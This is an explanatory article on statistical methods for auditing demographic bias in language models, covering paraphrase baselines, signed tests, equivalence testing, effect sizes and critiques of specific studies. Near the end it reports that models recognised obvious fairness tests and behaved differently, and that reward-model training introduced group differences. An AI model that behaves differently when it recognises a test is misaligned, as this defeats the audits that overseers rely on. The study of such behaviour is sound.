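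Ordinary rewording is a fair baseline only if it changes about as much text as the group cue does. An auditor who compared a one-word swap with a heavy rewrite would find almost any model unbiased, because heavier rewording changes more answers. When Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of the tokens, 5–6% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to two medical questions changed. When they reworded 60%, 13–14% changed.

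Let p be the original prompt, p′ the version with the demographic edit and p″ the baseline version. Let d be a measure of how far the answer moves, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities for the answer options. For each prompt i,

Δᵢ = d(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − d(pᵢ, pᵢ″),

and a paired t-test checks whether the average Δ is above zero. Pairing helps because some questions are much easier to tip than others.

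Since d is never negative, it records the size of a change and not its direction. For direction, Yang and colleagues use a signed regression,

yᵢ′ − yᵢ″ = β sᵢ + εᵢ,

where y′ and y″ are the model's outputs after the gender swap and after the baseline edit, s is +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male, and ε is random error. Suppose that, relative to the baseline, swaps to female lower the output by 0.6 on average and swaps to male raise it by 0.4. With equal numbers of both, β is (−0.6 − 0.4)/2 = −0.5. The remaining −0.1 is common to both swaps, so it can't be due to gender, and it drops out of β.

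### Reanalysing earlier findings

A model with 8 billion parameters changed 14.9% of its answers to 919 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after a gender swap and 14.1% after a paraphrase (p = 0.27 for the difference). A 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase (p = 0.038). So the first example used to argue against counterfactual audits also contains modest evidence of a gender effect in the larger model.

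MedPerturb is a set of 100 patient descriptions. Its creators concluded that changing gender and style swayed models' decisions more than clinicians' decisions. Yang and colleagues reran the study on two Llama models with three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient could manage at home. They tested four edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hesitant words such as "maybe", and adding colourful language. With five measures of change, this made 120 tests. Five were significant after correction, all for colourful language in the smaller model. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question, even when compared with the fixed sentence.

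(The five may be slightly flattering to the edit. Colourful language often changed more than half the tokens, and the paraphraser couldn't always keep up, so the baseline was gentler than it should have been. Yang and colleagues doubt that this explains the result.)

Yang and colleagues also used a permutation test to compare the same edits against sampling variation alone. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did. In 12 of those 14, the paraphrase test did not show that the edit had a larger effect than rewording. This is the best evidence that an auditor shouldn't rely on a permutation test alone, but it has two limits. Ten of the 12 combinations involved changes of style, and only two involved gender. The two tests also differ in more than their baselines. The permutation test used ten sampled answers per prompt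 and checked for any difference. The paraphrase test took two of its five measures from internal probabilities and the other three from a majority vote over three sampled answers, and it checked whether the edit had a larger effect than rewording. Yang and colleagues don't try to estimate how much each of these differences contributed.

DiscrimEval contains decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, that state the person's age, race and gender. Yang and colleagues compared 14 profiles with a white 60-year-old man across 70 scenarios. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. But none of the 14 differences was significant in either model when compared with the effect of paraphrasing the prompt.

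Two controls checked whether the method was too strict to find anything. The positive control swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The two models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, and every measure was significant. The negative control made the patient one year older and asked the same question. The p-value for one of the five measures fell just below 0.05 in the smaller model, and none did in the larger one. The controls show that the method detects a very large effect and mostly does not flag a trivial one, but the effects that worry auditors lie between the two.

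Bias-in-Bios, a dataset of real professional biographies, is a more useful check. Yang and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse. Changing the biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which cuts the odds by roughly 40% (p far below 10⁻²⁰). But in the larger model, the gender swap flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. A shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer because the log-odds varied so widely between biographies, with a standard deviation of 15 to 20.

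### Size without direction

A shift of 1.00 in DiscrimEval was not significant, but a shift of 0.5 in the biographies was highly significant. This is partly because there were far more biographies and partly because the DiscrimEval tests ignored direction. In an invented example, an auditor records how often a model mentions flexible hours, using so many answers that sampling variation is negligible.

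| Scenario | Man's name | Woman's name | Man's name, reworded request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing manager | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Receptionist | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Nurse | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Accountant | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Average size of change | | 10 points | 10 points |
| Average change | | +10 points | 0 |

Using a woman's name changes the rate no more than rewording does, but the name raises the rate every time, while the effects of different rewordings cancel out. This matters to users because a woman has the same name in every question she asks, so its effect on her answers doesn't cancel out.

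Yang and colleagues say that their regression doesn't apply as directly to DiscrimEval, where every profile is compared with one reference. But they had the log-odds for each paraphrase and could have tested whether the average shift after "Black" differed from the average shift after rewording. The "0 of 14" result means that the labels did not move individual decisions detectably further than a paraphrase did. Without that test, we don't know whether the labels moved decisions more consistently in one direction.

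Their reanalysis of Q-Pain, a set of 50 cases about pain treatment, has a different weakness. In the old model GPT-2 Large, five of 28 comparisons between demographic groups were significant, and in four of the five a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect. This overlap doesn't show that the paraphrase effects explain the group differences. The signed regression, which compares the effects directly, showed no racial effect beyond that of the paraphrase in GPT-2 or in two newer models, though a small effect could easily go undetected with only 50 cases.

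Flip rates are an especially weak measure of a consistent shift, for a reason that Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, work out exactly. Let p and q be the chances of "yes" under two versions of a prompt. If an auditor draws one answer to each, the chance that they disagree is

½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

The first part is the *instability floor*, the rate at which answers to an identical prompt disagree, averaged over the two versions. The demographic effect is squared, so a shift of 10 percentage points adds only one point to the flip rate. Even a gap as large as 70% versus 30% adds only 16 points to a floor of 42%, which gives the 58% disagreement in the earlier example about flexible hours.

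Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the floor for six models making medical decisions about 16 invented patients. It ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so a flip rate of 10% could be alarming for one model but not for another. They recommend a signed paired test, which uses only the pairs that disagree and tests whether more of them favour one group than the other. If 60 pairs disagree and 42 of them favour the man, the p-value is about 0.003, however high the floor is.

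### A noise floor for bias scores in other languages

*Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) shows the same contrast in real data. It examines whether models that score lower on stereotype tests in other languages are less biased in those languages. The lower scores could instead come from translation, which changes the wording and tokens along with the language. The score compares how probable a model finds a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation of the same text, with 0.5 as neutral. Ten open models averaged 0.536 on 362 English items.

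Kumar measured how far scores move when the language stays the same by translating the English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, and by having a language model rewrite 100 of them. These rewordings moved the average by about 0.008 in either direction, which is the *noise floor*. Translation into another language lowered the average in all 70 combinations of model and language, by 0.007 in Spanish and up to 0.030 in Hindi.

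To test each drop, Kumar calculated every item's change from its English original. If the language had no effect, each change would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the test flipped the signs at random 20,000 times and counted how often the average was as large as the real one. The test confirmed 28 of the 70 drops and detected no change in any of the 30 comparisons between English and reworded English. When Kumar averaged the models and compared translation directly with rewording, the drops in Hindi, Korean and Swahili were clearly larger than those from rewording. Arabic, Chinese and French were borderline, and Spanish showed no detectable difference.

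Individual items changed almost as much after rewording (a standard deviation of 0.20) as after translation (0.21), so comparing only the sizes of the changes would have shown little difference. The effect of language was visible because the changes after translation tended to go in the same direction.

Kumar also planted disparities in the reworded English scores by adding shifts of known size. The test detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs, 0.04 in 70% and 0.02 in only 19%. Several of the observed drops were near 0.02, so many of the 42 unconfirmed drops could be real.

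An item's English score predicted its reworded score fairly well (a correlation of 0.48) but its translated score poorly (0.23). This drop was well beyond the noise floor, but it did not mean less bias. Scores in other languages were about as far from neutral as in English, and rewording an item within Hindi left its score nearly unchanged (0.84). The models seem to have preferences in Hindi that are about as strong as in English but follow a different pattern, although the translations may also have changed what some items express.

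### How much of an answer comes from the wording

Researchers who give personality tests to models playing invented people face the same difficulty. To address it, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, used every combination of five personas and five equivalent versions each of the persona's description, the instructions, the questionnaire item and the answer symbols (such as 1–5 or A–E). They gave the resulting 3,125 prompts per item to 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters.

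The study compared answers on the five-point scale using the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the amount of probability that has to move multiplied by how far it moves. If half the probability shifts from "agree" to "strongly agree", the distance is 0.5. If it shifts three steps, from "agree" to "strongly disagree", the distance is 1.5. On a standard personality test, the answers to two equivalent prompts for the same persona were 0.5 to 1.05 steps apart on average, depending on the model.

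Schwager and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation each component explained. The *artifact share* is

A / (A + P),

where A is the share of all variation explained by the four components that shouldn't matter and P is the share explained by the persona. If A is 26% and P is 20%, the artifact share is 57%. For most models it exceeded 50% on most items, and it did so on some items even in the largest models. Instructions and answer symbols usually moved the answers more than paraphrases of the persona or the item did. An auditor who rewords only the request may therefore miss the parts of the prompt that have the most influence.

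The personas came from a general collection, and Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that these may contain too little information about the traits being tested. Five personas with more distinct personalities would have raised P and lowered the artifact share. The share also doesn't measure how consistent a group difference is across wordings. Suppose a woman's name raises the rate of some advice from 50% to 60%, while rewording shifts the rate with a standard deviation of 15 points. The artifact share is then 225 / (225 + 25) = 90%, but an auditor who tries both names under every wording can still measure the 10-point gap precisely, because the effects of wording cancel.

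The format of an audit can affect the results as much as the cue does. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first helped an applicant by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on the same ranking was 0.049. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. An auditor should place each group in every position equally often.

### What the paraphrase baseline can't settle

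Any rewording may change the meaning. Yang and colleagues present the change from "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense" as a successful match, but "fairly" is arguably a little stronger, and the difference might matter to a doctor. If paraphrases alter the facts of a case, the answers change for good reason. This makes the baseline too large, and a real demographic effect may fail to exceed it.

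The samples were also small, with 100 patients in MedPerturb and 70 scenarios in DiscrimEval. Yang and colleagues say that a null result means the edit was indistinguishable from the baseline, not that it had no effect. Showing that an effect is negligible requires an equivalence test.

For free text, the biggest obstacle is the choice of measure. In simulations, measures based on internal probabilities were far more powerful than flip rates and similar counts. When a model answered "yes" in 99 of 100 cases, two of the count-based measures never detected an effect of any size. But these probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models, and for a page of salary advice, the probability of the first word carries almost no information about the advice. Researchers can instead sample answers repeatedly. Schwager and colleagues point out that their method needs only a distribution of answers,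 from any source.

### Building the comparison for free text

Yang and colleagues describe the paraphrase as one of many possible baselines, and the best choice depends on the cue. For a name, the best baseline is probably another name from the same group. Replacing Emily with Anne changes the same part of the prompt as replacing Emily with Greg, but doesn't change the gender.

| Group cue | Edit under test | Possible baseline edit |
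|---|---|---|
| Name | Emily → Greg | Emily → Anne |
| Label | "I am a younger professional" → "older" | "I am a left-handed professional" → "right-handed" |
| Pronoun | "She has a degree" → "He has a degree" | "She has a degree" → "She holds a degree" |
| Dialect | Standard English → African American English | Standard English → an equally heavy standard English rewrite |

With scored criteria, an auditor can test several names in every wording of a scenario and calculate the gap between women's and men's names within each wording. Neither name is the original, so the effect of editing the prompt can't favour one gender. The mixed-effects model already compares the gap between genders with the variation among names of the same gender. It needs two more random effects, one for wording and one for how much the gap changes with the wording. If the gap keeps the same direction across names and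 wordings, ordinary prompt sensitivity is a poor explanation for it.

Similarity scores have no direction, so they need an explicit baseline. Let S_mm and S_ww be the average similarity among answers to a man's name and among answers to a woman's, and S_mw the average between them. The distance between the two groups is

G(m, w) = ½(S_mm + S_ww) − S_mw.

In the earlier example with averages of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.50, G is 0.10. The auditor then rewords the man's request and calculates the same distance between answers to the two versions. If answers to the reworded request have an average similarity of 0.60 to each other and 0.54 to answers to the original, the distance is 0.06. The name has then moved the answers 0.04 further than rewording did. The auditor repeats this for every scenario and applies Kumar's sign-flip test or a paired t-test to the differences. This comparison can miss a consistent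 shift, as in the table on flexible hours, so it supplements scored criteria rather than replacing them.

Gendered words in the answers would inflate G(m, w) but not the baseline. Demir and colleagues wrote a simple rule that swaps words such as "she" and "he", or "Black" and "White", throughout an answer while leaving phrases like "White House" alone. The rule doesn't change names, so the auditor has to replace those separately.

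No published audit of free-text advice appears to have made this full comparison. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, for example, attribute differences in answers across their eight identity sentences to the identities, but they did not include a sentence about handedness to measure how much any such sentence changes the answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues include an irrelevant attribute and a rare word as controls in their design, but their results cover only repeats of the identical prompt.

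*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the group cue from ordinary rewording. Zhang, Wu and colleagues inserted "White", "Black" or the irrelevant word "standing" in the same place in questions with fixed answer options. Averaged over five models, "White" raised F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by 0.025 and "Black" raised it by 0.102, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008. Adding a word therefore doesn't by itself explain the average effect of "Black". However, two of the five models barely responded to any of the words, and in one of those two "standing" had the largest effect.

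Zhang and colleagues also had ten models continue texts freely, and GPT-5.2 scored the continuations for bias from 0 to 100. Adding "White" to prompts about gender raised the score in all ten models, by 1 to 11 points. This task had no placebo, so adding any adjective could have caused some of the rise.

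## Deciding whether a difference is large enough to matter

With enough answers, a study can show that a group cue causes a difference even when the difference is too small to affect anyone. Suppose a model mentions stock options in 50% of answers to prompts with men's names and 49% of answers to prompts with women's names. With 2,500 independent answers per group, the p-value is about 0.48. With 100,000 per group, it falls below 0.00001, although the gap is still one percentage point.

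An auditor can easily generate enough answers to make almost any real gap statistically significant. Bosnjakovic (2026) encountered this problem in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, which compares AI developers rather than demographic groups. With several hundred scores per developer, a difference of a tenth of a point on a five-level scale was enough for significance. Bosnjakovic therefore counted a difference only if it was significant after correction and Cohen's d was at least 0.2. The A, B and C classes for exam questions combine significance and size similarly.

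### An effect size can mislead too

In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) had five models explain hiring, medical, credit and legal decisions about pairs of people who differed only in demographic group. Across 400 pairs of explanations, all eight measures of length, tone and vocabulary differed between groups. Every p-value was below 10⁻⁶², while effect sizes ranged from small to large.

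These figures are not evidence of bias, because Veldanda ignored the sign of each difference and tested whether the typical size was above zero. Two texts rarely have exactly the same length, so the test would give a tiny p-value even if the names had no effect. The effect sizes have the same flaw. Each is the average absolute difference divided by its standard deviation. If the signed differences were pure noise from a bell curve centred on zero, that ratio would be

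√(2/π) ÷ √(1 − 2/π) ≈ 1.32,

which is higher than any of the eight reported values (0.46 to 0.86). The "large" gap in hedging amounts to roughly one extra "might" per 200 words.

The signed averages are more informative. On average, explanations about women were 17 words longer than those about men, and explanations about racial minorities were 2 words shorter than those about white people. Four of the 25 averages were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one. All four were for gender or religion, which is a reason to look at those categories again, but this result is far weaker than the headline claim.

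### What each measure of size hides

The table applies the common measures to three invented pairs of rates.

| Rates in the two groups | Gap in points | Odds ratio | Log-odds | Cohen's d | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 40 | 5.44 | 1.69 | 0.87 | 0.082 |
| 51% and 49% | 2 | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.0002 |
| 3% and 1% | 2 | 3.06 | 1.12 | 0.14 | 0.0027 |

The difference in rates is the easiest measure to picture, since a difference of two percentage points means 20 more answers in every thousand. But it doesn't show the starting level, which matters if the feature is a dangerous error, because going from 1% to 3% triples one group's risk. The odds ratio and its logarithm reflect the tripling but don't show how few people it affects. They can also make a shift look important when it hardly ever changes the outcome, as with the biographies of professors and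 nurses.

Cohen's d drops the original units and depends on how much the answers vary. Suppose two models each recommend $500 less to women on average. If the standard deviations of their recommendations are $250 and $5,000, d is 2 and 0.1 respectively, even though the dollar difference is the same. Models that answer almost identically every time can produce extremely large values of d. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), which compares ways of prompting, d reached 10.98, partly because one set of scores barely varied.

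A divergence is useful for detecting a change, but it doesn't show the direction of the difference and has no everyday unit, so it is almost no help in deciding whether users should mind.

Differences in money or omitted warnings are easier to judge. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) measured bias in several units. It has 600 invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, under names that signal four racial groups and two genders. Fourteen models rated each appeal's priority from 1 to 5, ranked appeals side by side, and divided $10,000 among the claimants. Black claimants' ratings were 0.09 points higher than white claimants', while Asian claimants ranked 0.067 places lower than white claimants. The same models seemed to favour minorities in one format and penalise some of them in another. Each model's overall standardised demographic bias was between 0.03 and 0.08, well under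 the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a small effect.

The average gap between racial groups was $36 when the appeals differed only in the name, and $121 when they also described different situations, which disguised the test. For comparison, claimants whose trouble had an outside cause received $469 more than those whose own choices had caused it.

The rise from $36 to $121 may be partly noise. Lukk averaged the absolute gap between groups in each model, and random variation pushes that average up. Nearly all the models split the money equally between identical appeals, so noise added little to the $36. The amounts varied when the appeals differed, so some gap between groups would appear by chance.

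Averages in dollars also do not show how a loss is distributed. A gap of $100 could mean that the model gives every woman a figure $100 lower, or that it gives one woman in a hundred a figure $10,000 lower. It is best to report both groups' rates or averages in their original units, along with their spread, and to use standardised measures only to compare different criteria.

### Choosing the smallest difference of interest

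The *smallest difference of interest* is the smallest gap that would justify action. It becomes the *margin*, δ, in an *equivalence test* of whether the true gap is smaller than δ. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) requires researchers to derive the margin from the intended use and fix it in advance, in the units of the outcome.

For salary advice, a natural starting point is to convert the difference into money. On a salary of $80,000, one percentage point in the recommended raise is worth $800 a year, which most people would want to keep, while a twentieth of a point is worth $40. Other criteria need other margins. A five-point difference between groups may be tolerable in how often answers mention flexible hours, but not in how often they warn the user to seek urgent care. With that margin, a model could omit the warning for 5% of one group and 1% of the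 other and still pass.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, based their margin for a model's pain ratings on medical evidence that a change in a patient's pain matters clinically once it reaches about two points on a 0–10 scale. They set the margin at half that, one point. They acknowledge that the two-point figure describes changes within patients who have chronic pain and is generous for a gap between groups, so they repeated the test at 0.5 and 0.25 points.

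*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models and used a margin of five percentage points because its better and worse models differed by 30 to 48 points. That reasoning makes sense for choosing a model, but it would be a poor argument in an audit, since a large gap between models doesn't make a gap between men and women harmless.

Instead of choosing a margin, some researchers report the tightest one their data support, as in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of models' reports about themselves with more than 11,000 paired trials. This describes precision well. But as *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out, a margin taken from the data only rules out larger effects, and it doesn't establish that the remaining effects are negligible. If that margin is wider than any defensible one, the result is inconclusive.

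### Different, equivalent or undecided

The standard equivalence test is called *two one-sided tests*, or TOST. Let Δ be the true gap between the groups. An ordinary test starts by assuming Δ = 0, while TOST starts by assuming that the gap is at least as large as the margin, in one direction or the other:

Δ ≤ −δ  or  Δ ≥ +δ.

If the data reject both Δ ≤ −δ and Δ ≥ +δ at the 5% level, the auditor declares the groups equivalent. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for Δ lies between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests excludes 5% at one end.

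Suppose three auditors count how often a model mentions stock options, with a margin of five percentage points. The numbers are invented, and the answers are independent.

| Answers per group | Men | Women | Gap (points) | Standard error | p-value for zero gap | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50% | 40% | 10 | 1.57 | below 10⁻⁹ | 7.4 to 12.6 | Different |
| 10,000 | 50% | 48% | 2 | 0.71 | 0.005 | 0.8 to 3.2 | Equivalent |
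| 100 | 50% | 46% | 4 | 7.06 | 0.57 | −7.6 to 15.6 | Undecided |

With 2,000 answers per group, the whole interval lies beyond five points, so the gap is real and large enough to matter. With 10,000, the gap is significantly different from zero but also statistically equivalent within the margin, which means the name has an effect smaller than the auditor cares about. With 100, the interval includes both zero and a gap three times the margin. An auditor who looked only at the p-value would call the 10,000 answers evidence of bias and might call the 100 answers a clean result, even though the larger sample shows an effect too small to matter and the smaller one can't rule out a large effect.

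An interval from 3 to 9 points would also leave the question of importance undecided, even though it excludes zero.

The *minimum detectable effect* tells readers in advance how much an audit could miss. It is usually

2.8 × the standard error,

where 2.8 is 1.96 for the 5% significance level plus 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. In the table it is 4.4, 2.0 and 19.8 points. The auditor with 100 answers per group would often miss a gap of 15 points.

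Showing equivalence takes more data than many audits collect. If the true gap is zero and the rates are near 50%, an auditor needs about 1,700 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of declaring equivalence within five percentage points. A margin of one point requires about 43,000 per group. Answers that share a name or a scenario add less information than independent ones, so the standard error must come from a model that accounts for both kinds of overlap.

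An average gap can also fall within the margin because larger gaps in individual scenarios run in opposite directions and cancel out. A report should therefore include the mixed-effects model's estimate of how much the gap varies between scenarios alongside the verdict.

### One study with all these results

Young and Matthews gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, short cases of patients in pain. The patients came from four racial groups and two sexes, which the prompt either stated or implied through the patient's name. The first study used six cases that the researchers prepared with a language model's help, and the second added 50 cases written by a clinician. For each case, the models rated the patient's pain and made a decision about opioids.

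The pain ratings were equivalent. All 574 differences from a white man with the same case fell within one point, and on the clinician's cases 237 of 238 fell within a quarter of a point. Six differences were nevertheless significant after correction within individual configurations. In each, a Black patient received a higher pain rating or more opioid offers. The largest pain gap was 0.17 points, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.27. None of the six remained significant after correction across all 1,386 comparisons.

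The results for opioid decisions were less clear. The first study had only six cases, so it could not rule out gaps of around 20 percentage points, though its margin was ten. On the clinician's cases, 229 of 238 differences in how often the model offered an opioid were equivalent within ten points, but only 170 were equivalent within five. A *ceiling effect* weakens even these results, because nine of 17 configurations offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time and could hardly offer one to anyone else more often.

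Each model also wrote a sentence explaining its decision. Young and Matthews stored these sentences but didn't analyse them, so their study doesn't show whether the explanations differed.

### "The Audit Decides the Verdict"

Lukk found that, in charitable aid, minorities were ahead in ratings but behind in rankings. In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in sets of four. Before collecting data, the researchers named one primary test, whether the hiring gap between Black and white applicants changed with the format.

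The difference between the formats was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17, so there was no detectable change. That interval is wide enough to include a reversal of the size Lukk reported, so this result alone is inconclusive. The researchers had also planned 36 contrasts, comparing three racial minorities with white applicants and women with men in each field and format. None was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

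The equivalence tests are more informative. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from the gaps in *FairFund-Bench*, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings.

| Black–white gap | Estimate | Bound from the 90% interval | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, ratings | +0.047 points | 0.084 | 0.090 | Within the margin (p = 0.029) |
| Hiring, rankings, original sample | +0.022 places | 0.174 | 0.067 | Undecided |
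| Hiring, rankings, enlarged sample | +0.008 places | 0.052 | 0.067 | Within the margin (p = 0.013) |

(The estimate for the original rankings comes from the method used for the enlarged sample, and its bound from an earlier method with a wider interval.)

The rating advantage for Black applicants has a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.092. The advantage is about half the published size, just distinguishable from zero when tested alone, and just inside the margin. In lending it was similar, at 0.045 points, and its interval was clearly above zero before correction. A small preference in ratings is therefore still quite plausible, as Vohra and Ravikiran accept. When they reran two of the models in hiring with step-by-step reasoning, the estimate for those two fell from 0.075 to 0.009.

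With this margin, the test shows that the hiring advantage is smaller than the one in *FairFund-Bench*, but not whether it is harmless. If the margin were half as large, 0.045 points, the estimate itself would fall outside it.

The researchers added 12,000 ranked applications after seeing that their first ranking estimate was too imprecise. They disclosed the addition and kept it separate from the planned tests. They did not add rankings for lending or triage, where the smallest detectable gaps were 0.132 and 0.232 places, two to three times the margin, so those ranking results are inconclusive.

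### Checking that the audit can find a difference

A null result is more convincing if the same procedure finds a difference that is known to exist. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of four sizes in the triage rankings and tried to recover them.

| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
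| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, but only the two largest are distinguishable from zero. The audit can therefore detect large disparities in triage, but it can't reliably detect ones as small as those in dispute. Vohra and Ravikiran also reran the original aid appeals on their five models. Both gaps were in the same direction as in *FairFund-Bench*, and both intervals included zero.

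An auditor can test whether an audit detects a known disparity by planting one in the text. The auditor takes answers to prompts that use the same name, divides them at random into two groups, and deletes the sentence about stock options from a known share of the answers in one group. The judge model marks every answer, and the auditor runs the usual statistical analysis. This tests both the judge and the analysis. Changing the marks afterwards, as one would with ratings, tests only the analysis. A deleted sentence may be easier to detect than a subtle change of tone, so the planted difference should resemble the one the auditor is concerned about.

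### When the model recognises the test

In the disguised rankings, the models favoured the first-listed applicant by 0.11 places, more than the 0.067-place penalty under investigation. They also behaved differently when the test was obvious.

When the four applications in a set differed only in the names, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood, the models gave all four the same rank every time. The instructions allowed ties between equal applications, so these sets provide no estimate of what the models would do in practice. When asked to explain in their own words what such a request was for, the models also described 89% of the sets with different racial groups as tests of fairness or bias.

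Disguising the tests by having the applications also differ in quality worked much better. The models then described only 2% of the sets as tests of fairness. When the question was multiple-choice, they chose that description for 70% of the sets, but they also chose it for 74% of sets with no demographic contrast. Offering "a test of fairness" as an option evidently suggested the answer.

The ranking instructions may also explain why the reversal did not appear. Earlier side-by-side audits often forced models to choose between equal candidates, which may have caused part of the published effect.

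### What carries over to prose

Vohra and Ravikiran told the models to return numbers and no explanation, so their results can't show whether a rejected applicant would get a curt letter under one name and useful feedback under another. Demir and colleagues provide direct evidence that tests with fixed options can miss such differences. They trained a small model to assign similar probabilities to each next word whichever group the prompt named. The model did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests of bias, but in longer answers it inserted phrases about the person's group, and answers that began alike became less similar as they went on.

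The methods transfer better than the findings. An audit of salary advice can set its margins in advance, state the smallest effect it can detect for each criterion, plant disparities to test whether it finds them, and check that every group got the same scenarios. List position doesn't matter when a user asks a chatbot one question, but it could easily affect a judge model that compares two answers side by side. A model is less likely to recognize a test from a request with an ordinary signature than from four identical applications in a row, though stating one's race before asking about a salary may well make the test recognizable.

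### Large is not the same as wrong

The size of a gap doesn't show whether the model did anything wrong, because appropriate, harmless and harmful differences can all have the same effect size. A warning that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy is relevant to some patients and pointless for others, so a good doctor would give it to women far more often than to men. A slightly warmer greeting for one group is usually harmless, but a lower salary figure for the same job is worse help.

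The case for requiring counterfactual invariance is strongest when the group is irrelevant to the request. A user sees only one answer and can't tell that someone else got a better one. The differences may also serve no one's needs. Demir and colleagues took a model trained on conversations that mentioned no people and trained it further to earn high scores from a *reward model*, a program that rates the quality of answers. Its answers became more helpful but differed more between groups. The reward model gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person, so some of the differences were probably by-products of training.

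Demir and colleagues expect answers to stay the same across groups only for some prompts. They sorted about 2,500 pairs of prompts into those that should get the same response, those where a good response needs the demographic information, and those where either is acceptable. For the first group, they used judge models to check whether the substance of the advice stayed the same, whether the answer assumed equal capability, whether the tone was consistent, and whether the answer avoided irrelevant remarks about the person's group. They concede that their labels are contestable value judgments. They also object that OpenAI's harmful-stereotype rating applies one standard to every task without specifying where a difference is warranted.

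Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue for allowing differences in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. A model that never distinguishes between groups could get a perfect score on 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed. But US law sometimes does distinguish between groups. The United States has drafted men and not women. An American shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for an employee who wears a hijab but not for one who wears a baseball cap, so a model that gives both employees the same answer about their rights would misinform one of them.

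Their benchmark has 16,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of them the right answer picks out one group, and in the other half it treats both alike. Let A be the number of questions in the first half on which the model picks the correct group, and N the total number in that half. Let W be the number in the second half on which it wrongly picks a group. Then

difference awareness = A / N,
contextual awareness = A / (A + W).

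A model that treats everyone alike scores 0 on difference awareness. On a test with 1,000 questions where one group is the correct answer and 1,000 where no group is, a model that always picks a group, and picks the correct one whenever there is one, scores a perfect 1 on difference awareness but only 1,000 / (1,000 + 1,000) = 0.5 on contextual awareness. A good model needs high scores on both. Wang and colleagues also separate questions of fact, such as what the law permits, from questions of value, such as which insult does more harm. Someone who rejects the values behind the second kind of question can reasonably reject the scores on it.

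Models may be able to do better on these questions than they do by default. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, first asked models whether the situation justified different treatment and then asked for a decision. This gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of ten models and four sets of value questions. A model that found relevant differences everywhere would also score high on difference awareness, so contextual awareness has to be measured too.

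Both positions require someone to judge each scenario before judging the answer, so they conflict less than they appear to. That judgment can be hard, as with salary advice. Suppose a model warns women more often that an employer may react badly to a firm request. If employers do react that way more often to women, the warning is useful. But that doesn't mean the model should recommend a smaller raise, because the user can weigh the risk herself. An auditor who scores the warning and the recommended figure separately can accept the difference in warnings and object to the difference in figures.

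### Weighting harm by setting

Unjustified differences also vary in how much damage they do. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, weight bias by the setting in which it occurs. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health count as severe, with a weight of 3. Education, recommendations and translation are moderate, with a weight of 2, and news summaries and general chatbots are mild, with a weight of 1. If s_d is a model's fairness score on dataset d, from 0 to 1, and w_d is the weight, the overall score is

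HALF = 100 × Σ w_d s_d / Σ w_d.

Mekky and colleagues applied this to eight models, now old, on 12 datasets. Their scores don't support their claim that weighting moved GPT-4.1 from second place to fourth, which they treat as evidence that ignoring severity can mislead. For all eight models, the figures they label as unweighted match the scores on a single dataset, BBQ. GPT-4.1 ranks fifth by both a plain average of the 12 datasets and the weighted score. Compared with the plain average, weighting only swaps second place with third and seventh with eighth.

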